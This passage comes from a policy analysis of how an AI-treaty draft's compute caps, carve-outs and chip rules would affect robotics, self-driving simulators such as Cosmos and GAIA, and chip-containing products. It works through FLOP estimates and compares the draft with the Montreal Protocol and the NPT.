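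But the new base model might not raise the limit for the robot training that follows. Scher and colleagues also count any run after a model's pre-training as post-training, so the 10^23 limit, read literally, applies to later training of new models too. They say in their commentary that they meant the limit for models created before the agreement, so the literal reading is probably a drafting error. A cautious company could mix its robot data into the first training run, if inspectors accepted that this was still pre-training, but it would then have to repeat the whole run whenever it wanted a substantially different robot model.

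Adapting an existing robot model to a new job would be much easier. *HAF-VLA* (2026) describes fine-tuning GR00T N1.7 for a humanoid on eight A100s for 20,000 steps of 160 examples each. At 1,000 tokens per example, that is about 6 × 10^19 FLOP. A company could do this around 170 times before the total reached even the Monitored Threshold. Factories and warehouses could keep teaching new tasks to robots whose underlying models existed before the treaty.

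Research projects would be more likely to exceed the cap if negotiators closed the draft's loophole for successive runs. *LAP* reports about 200 large training runs, including comparisons with other methods. Together they took 256,000 chip-hours, or roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, although the run that produced each final model used less than 10^22. A rule that added up all the training in a project would ban work like this, but one that added up only the training behind a single finished model would allow it.

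Simulation raises another counting problem. When a robot learns by trial and error in a simulator, much of the computation goes into working out how objects fall and collide. These physics calculations don't themselves adjust the model's parameters, but they are part of a process that does. Negotiators would need to specify whether they count toward the cap, as they would for a language model's practice attempts during training.

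### Whether better robots need bigger training runs

Several experiments suggest that robots keep improving with more training. Zheng and colleagues trained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of human video. They then fine-tuned each model to control a robot with two dexterous hands on five tasks, such as sorting cards and transferring liquid with a syringe. Most tasks had 100 robot demonstrations. The average completion score rose from 0.30 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no sign of levelling off.

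The models' errors in predicting human hand movements on unseen video also fell steadily, by about 0.002 with each doubling of the data. Zheng and colleagues report this formula for the error L:

- L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

The paper defines D as hours of video, but D is probably in thousands of hours, because otherwise the formula would give a negative squared error above about 3,000 hours. The formula fits the five points almost perfectly, but it cannot hold indefinitely because the error cannot fall below zero.

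Other developers have found similar trends. *IronMind* (2026) reports that raising training data from 250 to 10,000 hours increased a humanoid model's progress towards its target from 14.7% to 44.9% in tests on recorded data. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) analysed 327 papers to see how data, model size and computation affected performance. According to *Physical AI* (2026), the analysis found that performance generally improved with all three, and faster than on language tasks.

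*Physical AI* also describes the largest data set in any of these studies, more than 270,000 hours of real-world object handling, which the start-up Generalist AI used to train models. Models with about a billion parameters eventually stopped improving as the data grew, while those with 7 billion or more kept improving. This suggests that a robotics company with enough data will also want a larger model, and training FLOP rises with both data and model size.

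These results are good evidence that more data helps, but weaker evidence about the effect of more computation alone. In the EgoScale experiment, models trained on only 1,000 or 2,000 hours of video stopped improving or got worse as training continued, so more computation on the same video would not have helped. Earlier work that Zheng and colleagues cite found that new environments and objects helped much more than extra demonstrations of the same kind. *Physical AI* warns that controlled studies are still rare and that nobody has established a reliable link between prediction error and success on a working robot.

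Collecting the data is also likely to cost more than the computation. If Generalist AI had paid people only $10 for each of its 270,000 hours of data, it would have spent $2.7 million. That is 27 times the cost of renting the computers for a training run at the MIRI draft's post-training limit.

The review by Rivière and Denain shows that robots are still far from doing most physical work. In February 2026, robots were used commercially mainly for navigation and for simple handling in controlled places.

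| Task | Robot or developer | Reported performance | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking goods and unloading boxes | Amazon Vulcan, Boston Dynamics Stretch | Over 99% reliable, according to roboticists | Commercial use |
| Folding towels | DYNA Robotics | Over 200,000 folded for 10 clients in three months, 99% of acceptable quality | Commercial use |
| Sorting parcels | Figure | About 95% accurate, four times slower than a worker | Laboratory |
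| Folding clothes | Physical Intelligence | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | Laboratory |
| Difficult tasks such as turning a key | Physical Intelligence | About 52% success on average | Laboratory |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | University of California, Berkeley | Places planks while a person does the screwing | Early research |

A robot that succeeds at each step of a household job 95% of the time will finish a ten-step job without a mistake only about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 90% of the time. Rivière and Denain identify transfer, meaning the ability to cope with new objects and places without retraining, as the main bottleneck. Transfer matters more in homes than in factories, because a factory can keep a robot's surroundings stable, while families keep bringing home new objects.

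More varied data may help with transfer without making the robot precise enough. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats transfer and precision as largely separate problems. *Physical AI* cites an analysis in which the number of demonstrations required grows without limit as the tolerance approaches a certain minimum. Better sensors or hands might lower that minimum, and a training cap would not stop engineers from building them. Batteries are another constraint, since the best four-legged robots run for only about two hours.

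The evidence that robotics depends on ever stronger base models is more mixed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) describes robotics as only weakly tied to frontier AI so far, because ordinary vision-language models already understand commands and scenes well enough. One of Physical Intelligence's experiments supports this. According to Kadam and Parsa, adding web data to the training of its π0.5 model helped mainly with unfamiliar objects and had no statistically significant effect on overall success.

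DreamZero is the best evidence that a cap could hold back robotics. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes a model built on a video generator, so that it predicts what the cameras will see as well as how the robot should move. After training on about 500 hours of robot data, it averaged 62.2% progress on familiar tasks in new places with new objects. The best conventional model averaged 27.4%, although it had also trained on thousands of hours of other robot data. Most of DreamZero's failures came from mistakes in the predicted video, so a better video generator should improve its performance. A cap of 10^24 FLOP could hold back such generators.

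Frontier chatbots may also become more useful as planners. Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models to help the robots track their progress through a job. Anthropic found that general chat models with no robotics training could sometimes write their own tools to walk a four-legged robot slowly through a maze. They could not control a humanoid without a separate trained controller, but newer models had made real gains. Under a cap, robots could keep using existing planners.

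The evidence suggests that over the next few years, a cap on new base models would hold robots back less than data, reliability and hardware. The 10^23 limit is a more immediate problem because it restricts how much robot data developers can use with existing base models.

### When robot training would reach the caps

The disclosed runs do not show a clear growth rate. GR00T N1, from March 2025, is still the largest in the table, ahead of the 2026 models with known or estimated totals. But the companies most likely to have trained something larger keep their figures private. The dates below therefore start from GR00T N1 and use two assumed growth rates, the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI finds for frontier language models and a doubling every year.

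| Limit | Fivefold growth each year | Doubling each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | July 2025 | December 2025 |
| 10^24 FLOP | December 2026 | April 2029 |
| 10^25 FLOP | May 2028 | August 2032 |
| 10^27 FLOP | April 2031 | 2039 |

On either assumption, the largest robot runs have already passed the MIRI draft's post-training limit. Generalist AI's data gives another way to check this. EgoScale's training used about 11 examples for each second of video. If Generalist AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 270,000 hours at the same rate, with 1,000 tokens per example, the run would take:

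- 270,000 × 3,600 × 11 × 1,000 = 1.1 × 10^13 tokens
- 6 × 7 billion × 1.1 × 10^13 = 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP

That is more than four times the post-training limit but less than half the limit for a new model. The company may have sampled its data less densely, so this is not an estimate of what it did. But the figure shows that a leading robotics company could plausibly exceed 10^23 FLOP with data it already has.

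The fivefold assumption may be too high for later years. A robot has to react quickly, which discourages developers from making the model much larger, so most of the growth would have to come from data. At EgoScale's sampling rate, a 5-billion-parameter model would reach 10^23 FLOP with about 85,000 hours of recordings and 10^24 with about 850,000. But the largest disclosed data sets grew from π0's 10,000 hours in 2024 to Generalist AI's 270,000 in 2025. If developers can sustain anything like that growth, the 10^24 cap could start to affect robotics before the end of the decade.

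### Do general-purpose humanoids perform "specific tasks"?

The MIRI draft is meant to protect useful robotics. Article VIII, which restricts AI research, permits and encourages work on particular applications if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". Its examples include "robotics for specific tasks". Robots that weld, pick fruit or fold towels clearly qualify.

It is much less clear whether the phrase covers a humanoid meant to do any household job. Ai and colleagues call π0.7 a "generalist" and emphasise that it can combine skills to do things it has not practised, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. An official who focused on the words "specific tasks" could conclude that Article VIII leaves out this kind of general ability.

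The rest of the sentence supports a more generous reading, because the test is whether the research advances general cognitive abilities. A robot that can clean any kitchen may be no better at science or programming than the model its developers started with. It could be worse, since training a model to control a robot can damage its existing knowledge. Inspectors could check this by comparing the robot model with its base model on subjects unrelated to robotics.

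DreamZero would be a harder case because a model that predicts how a scene will change learns about physical cause and effect, which could help a general AI system plan. A better method of trial-and-error learning developed in a robot laboratory might also improve a chatbot. The draft separately restricts methods that would significantly increase the abilities of general-purpose systems, so officials would have to judge the training method as well as the robot.

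If negotiators replaced "specific tasks" with "physical tasks" and kept the condition about general cognitive abilities, it would be clear that a robot may do many different jobs. This change would not raise the FLOP limits, because Article VIII deals only with research. Article IV, which sets those limits, does not name robots among the possible exemptions, but it lets the head of the technical body add other safe activities. A company that wanted to train a household humanoid beyond 10^23 FLOP would have to persuade that official, and either the United States or China could veto the exemption.

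## Self-driving vehicles, simulators and the exemptions they would need

The model that steers a self-driving car would usually fit under a training cap, as would a robot controller. The simulators that companies use to train and test cars and robots are far larger. Nvidia's newest ones took roughly 3 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so under the MIRI draft a developer would need an exemption to build their successors. The draft names self-driving vehicles as a possible exemption. But the best simulators learn from video of all kinds and can do much more than simulate roads, so it is hard to say what that exemption should cover.

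### Driving models and world models

Self-driving companies increasingly train a single model to turn camera images into a planned path. The model learns from video recorded by a fleet of cars and from what each driver did next. It is fairly small because it has to run several times a second on a computer in the car. By the training rule, a company could train a 2-billion-parameter driving model on 83 trillion tokens before reaching 10^24 FLOP.

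Larger driving models perform better. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), from Alphabet's self-driving company Waymo, found that as the training budget grows, the best model size grows 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data. If both follow power laws, ten times the computation calls for a model about four times larger and 2.5 times as much data. Waymo's researchers also found that a small model could compete with a larger one, up to a point, by generating many possible paths and grouping similar ones, which a training cap would still allow.

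A world model has the larger task of predicting what the sensors will record after each action. *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the British company Wayve built for driving. About two seconds of video from five cameras take up 12,600 tokens, even after being compressed by a factor of almost 400. The car's actions over the same two seconds consist only of its speed and how sharply it turns.

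In training, Wayve's program mixed random noise into the compressed video, and the model learned to remove it using details such as the car's actions, the weather and the positions of other vehicles. Engineers can then start from pure noise and generate scenes that no car has recorded, such as the car veering into oncoming traffic, which nobody could safely try on a real road.

### How much computation the simulators took

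Wayve trained GAIA-2, which has 8.4 billion parameters, on 25 million two-second recordings, or about 14,000 hours of driving. Russell and colleagues give enough detail for an estimate:

- tokens: 460,000 steps × 256 examples × 12,600 = 1.5 × 10^12
- training FLOP: 6 × 8.4 billion × 1.5 × 10^12 = 7.5 × 10^22

That needs approval under the MIRI draft but is well below 10^24. Its successor, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters and ten times as much training data, according to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International. If Wayve made as many passes through the data as before, the run took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *World Models & End-to-End Approaches in Autonomous Driving*, a personal compilation and so a weak source, reports only a fivefold increase in computation, or about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. GAIA-3 could therefore be above or below the cap.

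Nvidia's simulators are much larger. *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a family of models that handle text, images, video, sound and the movements of robots and cars. The report gives the number of training tokens and the measured speed of the chips. For the larger released model, Super, the main video-training stage works out as follows:

- 17.86 trillion tokens ÷ 7.57 million tokens per chip-hour = 2.36 million chip-hours
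- 2.36 million × 3,600 × 673 trillion FLOP/s = 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP

On the 2,048 chips that Nvidia used, that is about 48 days. The same calculation gives 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP for the smaller model, Nano. The training rule gives lower figures, 3.4 × 10^24 for the larger model and 1.5 × 10^24 for Nano, because it leaves out the computation needed to compare each part of a long video with all the others. Both models exceed 10^24 FLOP by either method.

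They exceed the MIRI draft's post-training limit by much more. Nvidia built both on Alibaba's existing Qwen3-VL models, so training them again would count as post-training, and Super would exceed the limit of 10^23 FLOP by a factor of 57. A later stage, which added robot and driving actions, took another 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is over the limit by itself.

Nvidia's project to train its first world models was even larger. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) reports that the company trained them all on 10,000 H100s over three months. If the chips ran at a third of their theoretical speed throughout, the total was about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Split evenly among the eight main models, that is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP each, though the larger ones presumably took more.

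Waymo and Tesla have disclosed much less. Waymo has given no figure for its simulator. Tesla once wrote on its website that a full build of its driver-assistance software took 70,000 GPU-hours across 48 networks. That is about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP if the GPUs were A100s, but Tesla has since replaced that system. By mid-2025, Tesla reported computing power equal to 67,000 H100s at its Texas site. That capacity could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 13 hours and 10^25 in just over five days, although Tesla may never have made a single run that large.

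| Model | Approximate FLOP | MIRI draft, no exemption | Cap of 10^25 | Cap of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA-2 | 7.5 × 10^22 | Allowed with approval | Allowed | Allowed |
| GAIA-3 | 4 × 10^23 to 1.3 × 10^24 | Uncertain | Allowed | Allowed |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 2.8 × 10^24 | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 5.7 × 10^24 | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| First Cosmos models, all together | 2.6 × 10^25 | Larger models probably banned | Uncertain for the largest | Allowed |
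| Waymo and Tesla models | Undisclosed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A cap of 10^25 FLOP would leave Nvidia little room for growth, and the counting rule would determine whether it could even repeat Super. Super inherits training from Qwen3, a family of language models that Alibaba trained on about 36 trillion tokens. For a 32-billion-parameter model, that is 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If officials added this to Nvidia's own training, Super would total about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and exceed the cap.

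Companies could keep using today's simulators without an exemption. Nvidia has released the parameters of Cosmos 3, and under the MIRI draft another company could, with the inspectors' approval, train Cosmos 3 Super on about 310 billion more tokens. That is a generous allowance for specialising a model, since Nvidia used only about 50 billion tokens, or 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, to make a version of Super that turns still images into video. Developers would need an exemption mainly for the next generation of simulators.

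### The carve-out in Article IV

Article IV of the MIRI draft lets the technical body authorise "specific carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its Director-General considers safe. A carveout can either allow runs above 10^24 FLOP under the technical body's oversight or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

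The Executive Council appoints the Director-General for four years and can recall them at any time. The United States and China, the council's first two members, could each veto an exemption.

The version that accompanied the book in September 2025 lists the same activities and the same two forms, but has a different procedure.

| | September 2025 version | November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| To grant a carve-out | Two-thirds of the Executive Council must vote for it | The technical body authorises it |
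| To block one | More than a third of the council must withhold support | One council member must veto it |
| If the council does nothing | There is no carve-out | The carve-out stands |

If the council had two members, both governments would have to accept a carve-out under either version. On a council of 15, ten votes would be enough under the September rule, even if the United States or China objected. The November rule is quicker when nobody objects, but it lets any member block a carve-out permanently, which could invite bargaining. Vetoing a carve-out for self-driving vehicles in general would hurt carmakers in both countries, but if the technical body granted carve-outs company by company, each government could block those for the other's firms.

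The draft does not define the oversight for training runs above 10^24. For smaller runs that need approval, the technical body can demand copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if monitoring reveals worrying abilities. An exempt run would presumably face at least as much scrutiny. It would also have to use techniques from the approved list, because that rule makes no exception for exempt runs.

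The carve-out clause has no criteria for deciding what is safe, no maximum size and no expiry date, and it does not restrict what a developer may do with the finished model. It also doesn't mention the separate post-training limit. A company that used 3 × 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing world model would exceed that limit but stay below 10^24 FLOP, where the clause offers only a presumption of approval. Officials would probably read the clause as covering this run, but the drafters should say so.

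A larger problem with the phrase "self-driving vehicles" is that a driving simulator may be built on a general-purpose model. GAIA-2 simulates only driving, so it easily fits the phrase. But Waymo (2026) describes a simulator built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, which Waymo trained further on its own sensor data. Exempting Waymo's training would not help much if Google could not train a better Genie.

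### Can anyone define "narrow"?

Scher and colleagues want to stop more capable general models while allowing "safe and beneficial narrow AI models", but their list of definitions omits "narrow". Officials could test whether a model is narrow in several ways, and the table applies four of these tests to the three simulators that developers have described in most detail.

| Test | GAIA-2 | Waymo's simulator, including Genie 3 | Cosmos 3 |
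|---|---|---|---|
| The developer declares one task | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| The training data come only from that field | Nearly passes | Fails | Fails |
| The model does not transfer to other fields | Untested | Fails | Fails |
| General abilities do not improve | Untested | Untested | Passes on published scores |

Requiring developers to declare a task is the easiest condition to write into a treaty, but also the weakest, because they can describe the same training run in different ways. Nvidia calls Cosmos 3 a "general-purpose backbone", which does not meet the requirement, but a developer seeking an exemption could describe an identical model as a simulator for roads and warehouses. The declaration would help inspectors only if they could hold the developer to it afterwards.

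Inspectors could more easily check a limit on training data, since the MIRI draft already gives them access to that data. Wayve trained GAIA-2 on its own driving recordings, but it trained the part that compresses video to imitate DINOv2, an image model trained on images from the web. A strict data rule would therefore exclude GAIA-2 unless officials allowed this use of an outside model. Driving made up only 11% of the video used to train the first Cosmos models.

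The data test could also make simulators worse at the job that justifies the exemption. Waymo says most simulators in the industry are trained only on road recordings, which limits the situations they can simulate. Waymo's version of Genie 3 can show the rare events that safety engineers most want to simulate, such as a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant in the road, because Genie 3 was trained on a huge variety of video.

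For the transfer test, inspectors could give a model a small amount of training in another field and fail it if it beat a similar model trained from scratch. Cosmos 3 would easily fail, since Nvidia designed the family to be adapted in this way. Nano led three robotics leaderboards after further training on a data set with 350 hours of robot-arm recordings, and a version of Super became the top open-weight image generator on another leaderboard. But a model for recognising road signs might also transfer to medical images without being dangerous, so this test would exclude many harmless systems from the exemption.

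The most relevant question for an exemption is whether the model gains the general abilities that the treaty is meant to hold back. Super scored 73.7 on general visual-reasoning tests, compared with 72.8 for the Qwen model it started from. On driving questions, Super scored 79.3 and the Qwen model scored 40.7. The improvement seems to be mostly specific to driving, which suggests that officials could exempt a model like Super without allowing a big step in general reasoning.

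However, Cosmos 3 has one set of parameters for understanding and answering questions and another for generating images, video, sound and actions. Nvidia froze the first set during the main video-training run, so the 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP could not have changed the model's written answers. A video run of any size would therefore pass a test based on those answers.

Inspectors would have to test the model's predictions to find out what it had learned from the video training. They could check whether objects in its videos fall and collide correctly, then connect the model to a strong language model and see whether the pair plans better than the language model alone. Good tests may take time to develop. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* warns that no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers to judge world models in safety-critical uses.

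Inspectors also can't test a model's capabilities until it has been at least partly trained. But the technical body could use its powers over unfinished runs to grant an exemption in stages. A developer might train for another 10^24 FLOP, submit the model for testing and continue only if it passed.

Staged tests seem the best of these options for world models, provided that the developer also keeps the language component within the normal limits. The tests would not neatly define "narrow". A simulator that models physics in general is not narrow in any ordinary sense, so negotiators would do better to list the abilities it must not gain, such as planning cyberattacks or carrying out AI research.

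### How the Montreal Protocol granted exemptions

Governments faced a similar question every year under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 1992 they agreed that a use was "essential" only if it was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and had no acceptable alternative that was technically and economically feasible. Even for essential uses, a country could produce more of a chemical only if existing stocks were not enough.

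A government nominated a use and stated the quantity it wanted. A panel of technical experts reviewed the request and made a recommendation, and the parties to the treaty then decided at their annual meeting. The results varied widely:

- For 1994, the parties approved no new production of halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, because alternatives and recycled stocks were sufficient.
- Asthma inhalers that used CFCs received exemptions from 1996 to 2015, while manufacturers developed and tested replacements.
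- Under a related system of "critical uses", the United States received about 9,500 tonnes of the pesticide methyl bromide for 2005, more than a third of its 1991 consumption. By 2016, its last year, the figure was about 235 tonnes.

The methyl bromide case shows how generous an exemption can be when an industry says it isn't ready. It also shows the value of making countries reapply and justify each quantity, which the MIRI draft does not require.

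The Montreal criteria would be hard for a new driving simulator to meet. Its developer would have to show that it was necessary for safety, and there is little evidence for that. The survey *World Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether realistic simulation improves a car's planning or mostly supplies extra training data. Waymo's announcement shows many simulated hazards but does not measure how much they improved the cars' driving. The developer would also have to explain why existing simulators were not good enough, just as governments had to explain why recycled halon could not meet their needs.

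The comparison fails in two respects. Exempt quantities of CFCs and methyl bromide shrank as substitutes arrived, but developers of simulators would probably ask for more computation each year. The harm from a mistaken exemption would also be harder to limit. A few hundred tonnes of CFCs can do only limited damage, but anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it and adapt it for a purpose the exemption didn't cover.

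### Peaceful uses of nuclear technology

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy instead of granting exemptions one by one. Governments do not have to apply for the right, and it does not expire, but countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspections. According to Scher and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities under the treaty. A similar AI agreement would let any member train driving models under inspection, and neither the United States nor China could veto the training.

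The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and it designs its inspections to detect the loss of that amount. No comparable measure exists for general ability hidden in a driving model. Even with good measurements, a broad right such as the NPT's right to peaceful nuclear energy can cause problems. The treaty sets no upper limit on enrichment, and Iran enriched uranium to 60% while under inspection, although most power reactors use fuel enriched below 5%.

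Nuclear explosives built for peaceful uses are the closest parallel to a general world model. In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with them. Such a device is also a bomb, so the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids countries without nuclear weapons to build one for any purpose. The nuclear powers were supposed to provide the benefits to these countries as a service, but no country ever received them. Under the same rule for AI, a simulator's legal status would depend on what it can do, even if its developer intended it only for cars. Companies might still rent access to such a simulator from a monitored data centre, as long as its parameters stayed there.

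## Rules on chips, research and robot production that reach permitted activities

A treaty's other rules could still restrict a company that stays within every training limit. The MIRI draft restricts AI research, chip design, chip production and chip sales, and the scenario *AI 2040* would limit the number of robots. These rules are there mainly because a fixed cap gets weaker as researchers find better methods. Some of the rules would affect apps and robots more than the cap would.

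### Why a fixed cap gets weaker

Scher and colleagues take their estimate of a threefold annual fall in the computation needed for a given ability from Ho and colleagues (2024), while Barnett's range runs up to 60-fold. If the computation needed falls by a factor of g each year, the time before a capped run can match one that is R times larger today is:

- years = ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

The table applies this to a run of 10^24 FLOP.

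| Annual fall in computation needed | Time to match 2 × 10^25 FLOP with today's methods | Time to match 5 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.7 years | 5.7 years |
| 10-fold | 1.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 60-fold | 9 months | 18 months |

The larger target is the estimated size of Grok 4's training run. Even at the slowest rate, it would come within reach in under six years, but Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades.

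Better methods would also weaken the limit on unmonitored chips. At the threefold rate, inspectors would have to lower it from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year and to 0.6, or roughly two high-end gaming cards, after three. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. They would rather restrict the research that would make such monitoring necessary.

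They also worry that a sudden jump in efficiency could give inspectors little warning. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. A form of AI that did not use deep learning might need so little hardware that tracking chips would achieve nothing.

*AI 2040* addresses the same problem differently, by aiming to finish the necessary safety work within a decade or two. Astral Codex Ten explains that the plan has this time limit because some cheap measures could slow the improvement of chips and algorithms, but stopping it might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions". Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, adds that the participating countries would steer progress towards larger training runs and away from better algorithms, because they could switch off a data centre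 but nobody could recall a leaked algorithm.

### Cheaper inference and robot learning under the research rules

The September 2025 version of the MIRI draft, which accompanied the book, restricts any improvement to frontier-model methods that would raise a model's abilities or the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use". The November version covers only methods of training general-purpose systems, and only if they would significantly increase abilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation needed. Under both versions, officials would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which governments would monitor, and "banned" work, which nobody could fund, teach or publish.

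An app company that wants to make each answer cheaper could write better serving software, for example to process many users' requests together. That leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it seems to fall outside the frontier-model methods the draft targets. The company could also design a new model architecture that needs less memory, or find a better way to train a small model to imitate a large one. The September version would probably restrict both, because they make AI more efficient to use. The November text would allow them unless they also made general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to develop.

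The commentary on the November version is stricter than its text, saying the ban would need to cover advances in the algorithms used for inference as well as training. This has some logic, because cheaper inference also makes reinforcement learning cheaper. But halving the cost of the practice attempts in Xiaomi's run would have saved only about 22% of the total, so negotiators could reasonably leave ordinary work on cheaper inference unrestricted.

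Robotics would gain more from the November changes. The September version has no general permission for application-specific research, and it restricts training methods designed for consumer hardware. Robotics laboratories often work on such methods. The OpenVLA paper, for instance, shows how to fine-tune its model on consumer graphics cards. The November version drops the consumer-hardware clause and encourages research on particular applications.

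| Research | September 2025 version | November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Serving software that leaves parameters unchanged | Probably allowed | Allowed by the text, uncertain under the commentary |
| Architecture that makes answers cheaper | Restricted | Allowed unless it greatly helps to develop general systems |
| Fine-tuning on consumer graphics cards | Restricted | Allowed unless designed to evade the treaty |
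| Better way to record human hand movements for robots | Probably allowed | Encouraged |
| Robot learning method that also greatly improves chatbots | Restricted | Restricted |

A robotics company could still have inspectors in its laboratory. Scher and colleagues suggest placing American and Chinese auditors in organisations that used to do AI research, or whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted work. Governments could also interview researchers and track where they work. An engineer who left a chatbot company for a robotics start-up might still be monitored while doing work the treaty encourages.

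The head of the technical body could also change the definition of restricted research immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. A large company could assign its staff to other work for a month, but a start-up with a single product might struggle to keep its investors.

### Limits on making, improving and selling chips

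Members of the MIRI agreement would track each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could also limit annual chip production to prevent a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement. The limit is meant to allow for replacing old chips and for "modest expansion" in approved uses.

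The draft does not say how much expansion counts as modest. Suppose chips last five years and the council allows 10% growth. Factories could then produce chips equal to about 30% of the existing stock each year, 20% for replacement and 10% for growth. The world's AI computing capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold in a year, which required new chips equal to at least 160% of the existing stock. The limit would therefore cut production by about four-fifths.

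Existing services might not be affected at first, because the chips that companies now use to train frontier models would become available for inference. A business that planned to control thousands of robots with models in data centres would be affected more, because it would have to compete with every other use of AI for a nearly fixed supply of chips.

Both versions of the draft also restrict the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues point out that a data centre with efficient chips uses less electricity, which makes it easier to hide. But they define AI chips broadly enough to include graphics processors and the small AI accelerators in phones, and the research rules do not exempt chips made for robots.

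Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer designed for humanoids, draws up to 130 watts. Over two hours, it would use up to 0.26 kilowatt-hours, or 13% of a 2-kilowatt-hour battery. A freeze on chip design would do little harm to the battery life of today's robots. It would be a bigger obstacle to running much larger models on board later robots, because a model that needed four times the computation would use about half the battery in the same two hours on the same chip design.

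The restriction on better manufacturing methods would also hold back phones and laptops, because some of the same processes produce both chips for these devices and AI chips. By contrast, Scher and colleagues reasonably argue that monitoring chip production would have little effect on other products, because inspectors can easily tell AI chips from smartphone chips.

Trade rules would affect robot makers through their exports. Officials would normally approve sales of AI chips between members and refuse sales to countries outside the agreement. Sales of chip-making equipment would need the Executive Council's consensus even between members, because a country could use the equipment to build up an industry and then withdraw. Members would also need authorisation to sell outsiders non-AI chips made with a 28-nanometre process or better, a standard that dates from about 2011. Most modern phones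 and cars contain such chips.

The draft does not specify whether these rules apply to a chip inside a finished product. If they do, a manufacturer would need permission to sell an ordinary phone to a non-member, and would probably be refused permission to sell a humanoid robot containing a Jetson Thor. Negotiators would presumably exempt phones. Robots are harder because a buyer could remove their computers and connect them, although the buyer would have to pay for a whole robot to get each chip.

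Taiwan would need a special arrangement because its disputed status could keep it from signing. Its main chip manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. If the agreement treated Taiwan as an outsider, members would normally have to refuse equipment to TSMC, which makes most of their AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Taiwan observes without being a party. Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

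### When phones, office servers and robots count as a cluster

The MIRI draft's rules for covered chip clusters could reach machines that few people would call a data centre. A group of chips faster than 16 H100s counts if the chips are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if a network lets them share workloads. Any one of these is enough. The draft rates a chip by multiplying its speed by the number of bits in each value it handles:

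- one H100: 990 trillion operations a second × 16 bits = 15,840
- limit for a cluster: 16 × 15,840 = 253,440

The table applies this rating to other hardware, using the manufacturers' speeds.

| Hardware | Rating of each | Smallest number above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Phone accelerator, 35 trillion 8-bit operations a second | 280 | 906 |
| Jetson Thor robot computer | 4,140 | 62 |
| RTX 4090 gaming card | 5,285 | 48 |
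| H100 | 15,840 | 17 |
| B200, the H100's successor | 36,000 | 8 |

An office could keep two servers with eight H100s each, which together exactly meet the limit. A single server with eight B200s would exceed it. Because the draft sets the limit in terms of computing speed, a small business may own fewer machines with each new generation of chips.

The number of robots needed to exceed the limit depends on the computer each one carries. If each robot could do 250 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, 64 of them would total 16,000 trillion, just over the limit of 15,840 trillion. Nvidia advertises Jetson Thor at 2,070 trillion 4-bit operations a second, but half of that depends on skipping zeros, which the draft does not count. Multiplying the remaining 1,035 trillion by 4 bits gives a rating of 4,140, so 62 robots would exceed the limit.

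This is an interpretation of the draft's definition, and Scher and colleagues do not discuss robot fleets. Under a literal reading, a warehouse with 62 such humanoids would be a covered cluster because the robots work in the same building, even if they never exchanged any data. The owner would have to declare the warehouse, accept inspectors and get approval before moving a robot to another site. These rules would be especially hard to apply to parcel-delivery robots, which leave the building every day.

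On a literal reading, a retailer with 906 phones in its stockroom or a gaming café with 48 fast computers would have the same problem. Scher and colleagues clearly don't intend this, since they chose the limit to spare hobbyists and leave a more precise definition of AI chips to a later annex. They also mention that current AI chips can be recognised by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, a costly type that phones, gaming cards and Jetson Thor all lack. If the annex made that memory part of the definition, all three would be exempt.

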